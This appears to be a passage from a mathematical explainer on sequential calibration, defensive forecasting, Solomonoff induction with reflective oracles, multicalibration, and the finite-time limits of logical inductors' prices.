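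Suppose the possible forecasts are 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and keep a running total of the errors for each. The total at 0% can never be negative, and the total at 100% can never be positive. So there are always two neighboring forecasts where the lower has a total of at least 0 and the upper a total of at most 0. Say that the totals are +30 at 49% and −10 at 50%. The forecaster then draws 49% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. If x is 1 for rain and 0 for dry weather, the expected product of the old total and the new error is

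$$\tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 30 \cdot (x - 0.49) \;-\; \tfrac{3}{4} \cdot 10 \cdot (x - 0.50) \;=\; 7.5 \cdot 0.01 \;=\; 0.075.$$

The result no longer depends on the weather, so the opponent can hardly make the existing errors worse. Foster published a simple rule of this kind in 1999.

*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) outlines another proof, due to Sergiu Hart, that gives an upper bound on the error. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the opponent's true probability of rain each day and rounds it to the nearest whole percent. Over a million days, rounding adds an error of at most 5,000. Chance adds at most about 5,000 more on average, because it adds at most $\sqrt{n}/2$ on average for a forecast used $n$ times, and the sum of these bounds is largest when all 101 forecasts are used equally often. The total is at most about 10,000,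 or 1% of the number of days. By the minimax theorem of game theory, some randomized strategy does as well without knowing the opponent's probabilities. Over $T$ days, with about $T^{1/3}$ possible forecasts, the expected error is at most of order $T^{2/3}$, so the average error per day tends to 0.

A logical inductor cannot avoid the problem this way, because its price for each sentence is a definite number that traders see before they trade, and a sentence such as $\chi_n$ refers to that number directly.

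### Continuous tests

The other escape keeps the forecasts deterministic and weakens the tests. In 2004 Sham Kakade and Foster proposed *weak calibration*, which requires

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t \le T} w(p_t)\,(x_t - p_t) \;\to\; 0$$

for every continuous weight function w of the forecast. A continuous test cannot separate 0.4995 from 0.5, so Laplace's rule passes in the table above. On late days, the wet and dry days have nearly equal weights, and their errors of about +0.5 and −0.5 cancel. Kakade and Foster proved that some deterministic forecaster passes all such tests on every sequence.

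The *defensive forecasting* of Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer (2005) shows why continuity is enough. Imagine a bettor who announces, before the forecast, a continuous function S. If the forecast is p, the bettor will buy S(p) shares of "rain" at price p, or sell if S(p) is negative, and so gain S(p)(x − p). The forecaster can always prevent a gain:

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, forecast that p, and the bettor makes no trade.
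- If S is positive everywhere, forecast 100%. The bettor buys at a full dollar and can't profit.
- If S is negative everywhere, forecast 0%. The bettor sells for nothing and can't profit.

A continuous function that takes both positive and negative values must be zero somewhere, so there are no other cases. This argument fails for the contrarian bettor only because the bettor switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50%.

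The forecaster turns this into calibration by inventing a bettor who would profit from miscalibration. The simplest such bettor buys R shares, where R is the sum of all past errors x − p, and sells if R is negative. Each day R² changes by 2R(x − p) + (x − p)². The first term is twice the bettor's gain, so it is never positive, and the second is at most 1. After T days R² is therefore at most T, so the average error is at most $1/\sqrt{T}$ in absolute value, or 0.001 after a million days.

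These particular forecasts are useless. This S doesn't depend on p, so the forecaster says 0% or 100% unless R is exactly zero. A better bettor gives more weight to past errors on forecasts near p. The forecaster then has to cancel errors separately in each range of forecasts, which gives weak calibration.

Logical inductors use the same technique, with the pool of budgeted traders as the bettor. Forecasting one event a day only requires finding a zero of a continuous function. A logical inductor has to price many related sentences at once, so Garrabrant and colleagues need Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the idea to many dimensions.

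The harder difference to handle is when bets are settled. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer's bettor settles after every round, whereas a logical inductor's traders may hold shares indefinitely, and the market has to keep the pool of traders from gaining in any world that is still plausible.

### How fast the error can shrink

The best possible rate for exact forecasts is unknown. A bound of order $T^{2/3}$ was the best known for over twenty years, until Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues lowered the exponent by a small unspecified amount in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024). They also proved that an opponent can force an error of order $T^{0.54389}$, even if the opponent must fix the whole sequence before seeing any forecasts.

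Both results come from a game on a row of n cells. The first player points to an empty cell. The second player may erase any minuses to its left and any pluses to its right, then puts a plus or a minus in it. The first player wants many signs to remain, and the second wants few. The cells correspond to ranges of forecasts, and a sign shows the direction of the error there. Dagan and colleagues show that if the second player can keep the number of signs below order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ in n rounds, some forecaster achieves an error of order $T^{2/3 - \varepsilon/18}$.

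Dai and Fishelson improved both the second player's strategy and its translation into forecasts. Their exponent, 0.662942288, is the first explicit one below 2/3. For a million forecasts, ignoring constant factors, it lowers the upper bound from 10,000 to about 9,500, while the lower bound is about 1,800. The minimax step in these proofs shows that a forecaster exists but doesn't give an efficient way to compute its forecasts. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives an efficient randomized forecaster, also with an exponent below 2/3.

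For continuous tests, the question is settled up to constant factors. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, use the *smooth calibration error*, the largest value of

$$\sum_{t \le T} w(p_t)\,(x_t - p_t)$$

over all weight functions w with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. Forecasters who keep this error to order $\sqrt{T}$ were already known. It may seem obvious that they cannot do better, because a fair coin's results stray from the forecast by about $\sqrt{T}$. In fact a forecaster facing fair coins can keep the error far smaller by shading its forecasts. If there have been too many heads, it forecasts 51% for a while. The test w(p) = 1/2 − p penalizes this by only the square of the shading, here 0.0001 per toss.

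Ji and Gu therefore let the chance of heads move with the accumulated error. In a run of a million tosses, if heads are 100 ahead of the forecasts, the next toss lands heads with probability 57.5%. To reduce the lead, the forecaster has to forecast more than 57.5%, and going one percentage point higher now adds about 0.00085 to the expected error on the same test. If the lead reaches 333 in either direction, the opponent repeats the same outcome until the end, so that the lead can't shrink. Every forecaster then has an expected error of at least $9\sqrt{T}/155$.

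The same argument bounds the *calibration distance*, the total amount the forecasts would have to change to be perfectly calibrated. An explicit deterministic forecaster keeps this distance to at most $2\sqrt{T}+1$ on every sequence. For a million forecasts, the best achievable guarantee lies between 29 and 2,001. All these rates assume that each outcome arrives before the next forecast.

### Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle

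Kusum's predictor also sees each outcome at once, but it has a much larger stock of hypotheses. It is a variant of a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which predicts the next bit of a sequence by mixing hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. If K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for hypothesis ν, the mixture ξ satisfies

$$\xi(\sigma) \ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(\sigma)$$

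for every finite string σ of bits. This property is called *dominance*. A hypothesis with a 20-bit program can never give the observed bits more than about a million times the probability that ξ gave them.

No algorithm can list all and only the computable probability distributions, so Solomonoff's mixture must cover a wider class, and a computer can only approximate its forecasts in the limit. A program therefore can't use those forecasts to construct a rival hypothesis that is sure to belong to the class.

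A *reflective oracle* removes the obstacle. It answers whether a program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with probability above a given threshold. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 50%, so the random answer is allowed. With such an oracle, the mixture belongs to the class that it dominates, and so does every hypothesis that a program can compute from the mixture's forecasts.

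To prove unbiasedness, Kusum builds one of these rivals. Let p be the forecast that the next bit x is 1, let w be a weight between 0 and 1 that a program can compute from p, and fix a rational number y between −1/2 and 1/2. The rival, a *comparison measure*, multiplies ξ's probability for each possible bit by a correction factor:

$$\mu_y(x \mid \text{past}) = \xi(x \mid \text{past}) \cdot \big(1 + y\,w(p)\,(x - p)\big).$$

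If p = 0.4, w = 1 and y = 0.1, the rival gives 1 a probability of 0.4 × 1.06 = 42.4% and gives 0 a probability of 0.6 × 0.96 = 57.6%. The two probabilities always add up to 1, because the average of x − p is zero under ξ's forecast.

After n bits, the ratio of the rival's probability for the observed string to ξ's is the product of the correction factors. This ratio is also the wealth, in dollars, of a bettor who starts with one dollar and buys y·w(p) shares per dollar of wealth at ξ's prices. Because ξ dominates the rival, the ratio never exceeds a constant. If specifying the rival takes 100 bits in all, the wealth never exceeds $2^{100}$ dollars, so its natural logarithm is at most A = 69.3.

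Together with the inequality for log(1 + v) used for Unbiasedness From Feedback, this limit on wealth gives the earlier bound on the average error, A/(yW) + y. A rival with −y gives the bound in the other direction. Since y can be arbitrarily small, the weighted average error converges to 0 whenever the weights have an infinite sum.

This holds on every binary sequence, including sequences that no program could generate. It doesn't contradict Oakes's result, because a program that computes w(p) from ever better approximations to p can only compute a continuous function. If each bit is 1 exactly when ξ's forecast is below 50%, the forecasts converge to 50% for the same reason that a logical inductor's prices for the sentences $\chi_n$ do.

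### Learning rules that cover only some of the bits

The method of comparison builds on a problem that Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane studied in 2011. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. A good predictor should learn to predict the even bits, even though it cannot predict the odd ones. They showed that Solomonoff's original mixture can fail to do this, because an opponent who uses the mixture's forecasts to choose the odd bits can prevent the mixture's probability for the correct even bit from converging to 1. A normalized version, whose probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to 1, does learn every computable rule of this kind.

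Kusum proves the same for the reflective predictor. The rival hypothesis follows the rule wherever it applies and copies ξ's forecasts everywhere else, so the two differ only on the selected bits. Each time ξ assigns a probability of 1/2 or less to the correct value of a selected bit, the ratio of the rival's likelihood to ξ's at least doubles. If specifying the rival takes 100 bits, this can happen at most 100 times, whatever the other bits are, and ξ's probability for the correct value must approach 1 on the selected bits.

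The result extends to rules that state probabilities. If a computable rule correctly gives a 70% chance of a 1 at certain positions, ξ's forecasts there approach 70% with probability 1. For a rule that takes 100 bits to specify, the expected number of forecasts that miss by more than 10 percentage points is at most about 3,500. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane left open whether the normalized version of Solomonoff's mixture has this property, and Kusum's result does not settle it.

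A logical inductor can also learn part of a pattern. Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence that bit 2n of some computable sequence equals the bit before it. If every $\phi_n$ is provable, the price of $\phi_n$ on day n approaches a dollar, even if the individual bits are unpredictable.

### What the oracle and prompt outcomes add

The reflective predictor sees each outcome promptly, so its error converges however the bits are spaced. A logical inductor's error is guaranteed to converge only when it gets good feedback.

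The tests have no time limit because of the oracle. Any program may compute the weights from ξ's forecasts, while a logical inductor is tested only against formulas that an efficient algorithm can write. Kusum states the theorem for weights that depend only on the current forecast, but the proof also works for weights that depend on earlier bits, since the correction factors still average to 1.

No ordinary algorithm has these properties. If one did, the opponent from 1985 could be written as a program, and dominance would require the predictor to learn that program's behavior. A logical inductor is computable, and it prices sentences that logically constrain each other and whose outcomes arrive in any order, whereas the reflective predictor forecasts one bit at a time.

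### Efficient tests in machine learning and decision theory

In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim and colleagues introduced multicalibration, the standard that Farina and Perdomo apply to the doctor's forecasts. A predictor assigns a risk to each member of a population, such as a hospital's patients, and has to be calibrated on every group in a large class, for example all groups that a small program can recognize from medical records. In the usual setting, the cases are random draws from one population and the training data include outcomes, so a finite sample is enough to bring the predictor's error below a chosen level.

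A related idea, *outcome indistinguishability*, compares real outcomes with simulated ones. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2021. A test sees a person's record z, the forecast p, and an outcome, which is either real or the toss of a coin that lands 1 with probability p. The forecasts pass if no test in the class can tell the two cases apart. Write B(z, p, x) for the probability that the test accepts when the outcome is x. Its acceptance rates on real and simulated outcomes differ by

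$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,(x - p)\cdot\big(B(z,p,1) - B(z,p,0)\big)\,\big].$$

This is the forecaster's average error under a weight that depends on the person and the forecast. Detecting a simulated outcome is therefore the same as finding a bias. For a logical inductor, the corresponding weights are the market-generable weightings.

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer (2023) extend the approach to decisions in their theory of bounded inductive rationality. Their agent repeatedly chooses among options, such as a sure 40 cents or a ticket that pays a dollar if a distant digit of π is even, and learns only the reward of the option it takes. It estimates each reward in advance, and in the long run its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. It must also keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than it expects, and follow those whose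 predicted rewards are borne out. Such agents learn to value pseudorandom lotteries at their average payoff, which is 50 cents for the ticket if the digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem. The theory doesn't require prices for sentences the agent isn't making a decision about, so it has no counterpart to a logical inductor's coherence.

### The guarantees compared

| Forecaster | Sequences covered | When outcomes arrive | Tests | Average error |
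|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent Bayesian | Almost all, according to its own prior | Before the next forecast | Any rule that selects days in advance | Converges to 0 |
| Randomized forecaster | All, if the opponent can't see the current draw | Before the next forecast | Exact values of the forecast | Converges to 0 |
| Weakly calibrated or defensive forecaster | All | Before the next forecast | Continuous functions of the forecast | Converges to 0 |
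| Reflective Solomonoff predictor | All binary sequences | Before the next forecast | Computable, hence continuous, functions of the forecast | Converges to 0 |
| Multicalibrated predictor | Random draws from one population | With the training data | Groups in a chosen class | Below a chosen level |
| Bounded inductive agent | Sequences of decisions | At once, for the chosen option only | Efficiently computable hypotheses | Overestimation vanishes |
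| Logical inductor | Decidable sentences that an efficient algorithm can list | Eventually, after any delay | Market-generable weightings | Has 0 as a limit point |
| Logical inductor with good feedback | The same, on widely spaced days | In time for the next chosen day | Market-generable weightings on those days | Converges to 0 |

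## What the guarantees say at finite times and about single sentences

The theorems about logical inductors all concern limits, so they give no explicit error rates like those of several of the online forecasters just described. If the Ackermann digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, a logical inductor's diagonal prices for 7s eventually stay between 9 and 11 cents, but this may begin on day 100 or day $10^{100}$.

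### Any finite number of days can go wrong

The Closure under Finite Perturbations theorem shows that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, we could set every price in a logical inductor to zero on day 23, or ruin its prices on the first million days, and it would still be a logical inductor.

If a logical inductor priced "1+1=2" at $0 on day 23, a trader could buy 1,000 shares and make $1,000. But the trader could do this only once, and exploitation requires unbounded profits.

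The proof has to deal with traders whose orders depend on old prices. Suppose a trader exploits the original market by buying a number of shares of some sentence every day equal to that sentence's price on day 23, which is 0.4. In the altered market that price is zero, so the same trader would never buy anything. This can be fixed by writing the original price into the trader's program as a constant. From day 24 on, the new trader makes the same trades as the old one at the same prices, so their net worths differ by a fixed amount. The new trader therefore exploits the altered market, and it is still efficient because it needs only finitely many constants.

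Any finite list of prices is the beginning of some logical inductor, since we can overwrite the first days of any logical inductor with that list and the result is still a logical inductor. A finite record, however long and however good or bad, cannot prove whether a market is a logical inductor.

Early prices can also be wildly incoherent. In one of the paper's examples, a market has not yet learned how "and" works for two sentences, and on day 17 it charges 12 cents for "φ and ψ" but only 1 cent for ψ. Dividing the first price by the second would give φ a conditional probability of 1,200%. (The paper's definition caps it at 100%.)

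A logical inductor may price a sentence at exactly 0 dollars without a disproof, or at exactly 1 dollar without a proof. A Bayesian who did this could never recover, because conditioning leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged. A logical inductor does recover, by the Non-Dogmatism theorem: the limiting price of φ is above 0 unless the theory disproves φ, and below 1 unless the theory proves it. To see why, suppose the price of φ tended to 0 although no disproof exists. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, the next for at most 25 cents, and so on, halving the limit each time. It would never spend more than a dollar, but the value of its shares in the plausible worlds where φ is true would grow without limit.

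### How long a proof takes to show in the price

The price of a theorem tends to a dollar, but in general we cannot calculate how long this takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, no computable function gives, for each sentence φ and each rational ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem.

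If an algorithm could compute f, we could use it to find out whether any given sentence φ is a theorem. We would run two searches side by side, one for a proof of φ and the other for a whole number b and a day n > f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not a theorem, its price tends to a limit below 1 by Non-Dogmatism, so such a b and n exist and only the second search succeeds. Whichever search succeeds tells us whether φ is a theorem. But no algorithm can decide this for every sentence of such a theory.

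This result concerns how soon the price of an arbitrary theorem reflects its proof, and does not limit how soon diagonal prices become calibrated. The argument depends on sentences that may be undecidable, but the calibration theorems cover only decidable sentences, for which a search for a proof or disproof always ends.

Some logical inductors even price the Ackermann digits well from the start, again assuming that the digits are unpredictable. For any logical inductor, there is a day N from which its diagonal prices for 7s stay within a cent of 10 cents. If we change the diagonal prices before day N to 10 cents, the altered market is still a logical inductor, but it is never more than a cent off on the diagonal. The result about theorems still applies to it. We can similarly make a logical inductor that prices these sentences at 90 cents for the first million days. So no bound on the time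 to calibration holds for all logical inductors, and to get one we have to look at a particular algorithm.

### What slows down the algorithm in the paper

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct satisfies one explicit bound from the first day. The pool of budgeted traders gains less than 1 dollar in total, and the other members' losses can offset at most 2 dollars of any one trader's contribution. Trader k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of $2^{-k-b}$ in the pool, so its profit is always less than $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars in every plausible world. A trader with a smaller weight may therefore win more before the algorithm has to correct the prices.

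Suppose trader 20 on the list, with a budget of 1 dollar, buys theorems one share at a time whenever they cost less than 95 cents. To keep its orders continuous, it buys less and less as the price approaches 95 cents. Its profit stays below about 6.3 million dollars, and it gains at least 5 cents a share, so it can buy at most about 126 million shares. Another trader at position 20 might instead stake half its wealth each time on theorems that cost 50 cents. Its wealth would grow by half with every proof, which could happen at most 38 times.

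These limits are on the number of purchases, not days. The trader's shares tie up part of its budget until a proof arrives, or until the price rises and it can sell early. While it waits, the market can keep making the same mistake. If each proof takes 30 days, the bold trader needs about three years for its 38 purchases. If the proof of a sentence bought on day $n$ arrives on day $2^n$, the trader doesn't finish until a day whose number is a tower of 38 twos with a 20 on top.

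Trader k also starts trading only on day k. If the programs are listed in order of length, a 100-bit program typically comes at about position $2^{100}$, so it would start on about day $10^{30}$, with a weight of about $2^{-10^{30}}$.

On any day, the algorithm runs only finitely many traders, and each trades on only finitely many sentences. It prices all other sentences at zero, including infinitely many theorems. It also starts with no information about what the sentences mean. The deductive process supplies only constraints on their truth values, for example that sentence 8,517 is false, or that at least one of sentences 92,305 and 19,666 is true.

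In the limit, these delays do not affect the diagonal. By the Preemptive Learning theorem, if the price of every $\phi_n$ reaches 30 cents on day n or later, then the diagonal prices $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ have no limit point below 30 cents. The diagonal prices therefore eventually stay above any given price below 30 cents, but the theorem gives no date by which this happens.

Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definitions for clarity rather than speed. Their algorithm's running time depends on the order in which it lists the traders and tries out rational prices. They expect logical inductors in general to involve some trade-off between the time spent computing each day's prices and how fast the prices converge, but they leave open how large it is.

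### Which frequency should a price follow?

People usually want the probability of one particular sentence, such as "program P outputs 17 on input 32". Garrabrant and colleagues study sequences because a sequence relates such a sentence to similar ones. The example sentence belongs to the sequence of claims that P outputs 17 on input n, of which 5% might be true. It also belongs to the sequence of claims that P outputs n on input 32. At most one of those is true, so their frequency of truth tends to 0. A third sequence repeats the sentence forever, and its frequency of truth is 0 or 1. Choosing among such sequences is known as the *reference-class problem*.

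In the limit, a logical inductor's prices follow the finest distinctions that an efficient method can draw. Suppose that 10% of the sentences in some sequence about digits are true, and that a fast helper program flags a fifth of them, of which 30% are true. A typical thousand sentences would then look like this:

| | Sentences | True | Frequency of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 60 | 30% |
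| Not flagged | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

A price of 10 cents for every sentence would be calibrated. But selecting the flagged sentences is a market-generable weighting, and 30% of those sentences are true, so the sequence is not pseudorandom with frequency 10%. A trader who bought the flagged sentences at 10 cents would gain 20 cents a share on average.

Assume that no market-generable weighting can separate true sentences from false ones any further within either group. The price of flagged sentences must then tend to 30 cents. To see this, suppose it were below 28 cents infinitely often, and use the weights

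$$w_n = \mathrm{flag}_n \cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{0.01}(\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) < 0.29),$$

where $\mathrm{flag}_n$ is 1 if the program flags $\phi_n$ and 0 otherwise. These weights have an infinite sum, and every sentence with a positive weight costs less than 29 cents. The frequency of truth among them tends to 30%, so the bias cannot return to zero, which contradicts Recurring Unbiasedness. Similar weightings rule out other margins and prices that are too high, and they show that the price of the other sentences tends to 5 cents.

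The sequence is varied pseudorandom with probabilities 0.30 and 0.05. A more general theorem, Learning Varied Pseudorandom Frequencies, states that the diagonal prices for any varied pseudorandom sequence approach its probabilities $p_n$. The theorem also covers sequences such as clusters, because its proof uses a trader that never holds more than one undecided share in total.

Suppose a better program splits the 200 flagged sentences again, into a group of 50, of which 45 are true, and a group of 150, of which 15 are true. The prices must then tend to 90 cents in the first group and 10 cents in the second, instead of 30 cents in both.

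### What remains of the problem on a fixed day

This solution applies to whole sequences and does not determine the price of any one sentence on any one day. Changing a single term of a sequence does not affect its limiting frequencies. If we moved $\phi_{1000}$ from the digit sentences to a sequence of theorems, the limiting frequency would still be 10% in the first sequence and 100% in the second. So no theorem about either sequence implies anything about the price of $\phi_{1000}$ on day 1,000.

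A reasoner on that day also has to decide how far to trust a small sample. Suppose the deductive process has settled only ten flagged sentences, and three are true. If the flag were irrelevant and each sentence had a 10% chance of being true, three or more would be true about 7% of the time. It is unclear whether the next flagged sentence should cost 10 cents, 30 cents or something in between.

The earlier algorithm for irreducible patterns addresses this directly by searching for a simple class with no simple subclass whose frequency is clearly different. In the market algorithm, the answer depends on which traders have started and how much they have won so far. By day 1,000, the trader that follows the flag may already have moved the price if it is number 20 on the list, but it has not yet traded if it is number 2,000. Both lists produce logical inductors, whose prices that day may differ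 widely.

### Can such guarantees support an actual belief?

Anyone who asks for a probability wants to use it at a particular time. Suppose a logical inductor has run for a million days and now prices Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, at 95 cents. By Closure under Finite Perturbations, another logical inductor prices it at 5 cents on the same day. So the fact that the first market is a logical inductor is not by itself a reason to prefer 95% to 5%. One can object that guarantees of this kind never certify a belief anyone actually holds.

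Garrabrant and colleagues accept that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They compare their theory with Solomonoff's, which describes an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have nevertheless widely used Solomonoff's basic approach, which is to consult many experts, reward the accurate ones and penalize the complicated ones.

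Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will lead to a similar recipe for reasoning about logic. In their version the experts are traders who can see and correct the combined prices. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest that economists and game theorists could replace the logically omniscient agents in their models with logical inductors.

There is a formal link between the two theories as well. Add to the language new symbols $b_1, b_2, \dots$, each true or false, about which the background theory implies nothing. For a string σ of n bits, let $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma)$ be the limiting price of the claim that the first n symbols match σ. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues report that there is a constant C > 0 such that

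$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma) \ge C \cdot M(\sigma)$$

for every σ, where M is a universal semimeasure, the formal version of Solomonoff's mixture. They describe this as copying its successes "given enough time to think". The inequality concerns limiting prices, which the market may not reach on any day.

The reply answers the complaint that the algorithm is impractical well, since an ideal can be useful even if no one could run it. But anyone who gives it concedes the point about actual beliefs, and the comparison with Solomonoff is less favorable to logical induction at finite times. The dominance of his mixture holds on every finite string, so it limits the mixture's errors from the first bit on. The logical induction criterion sets no such limit, because it allows any prices on the first million days. The paper's algorithm comes closer, since it limits each trader's profit to $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$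 dollars. That limit depends on the trader's place on the list, however, and even a trader near the top may wait a very long time for each proof.
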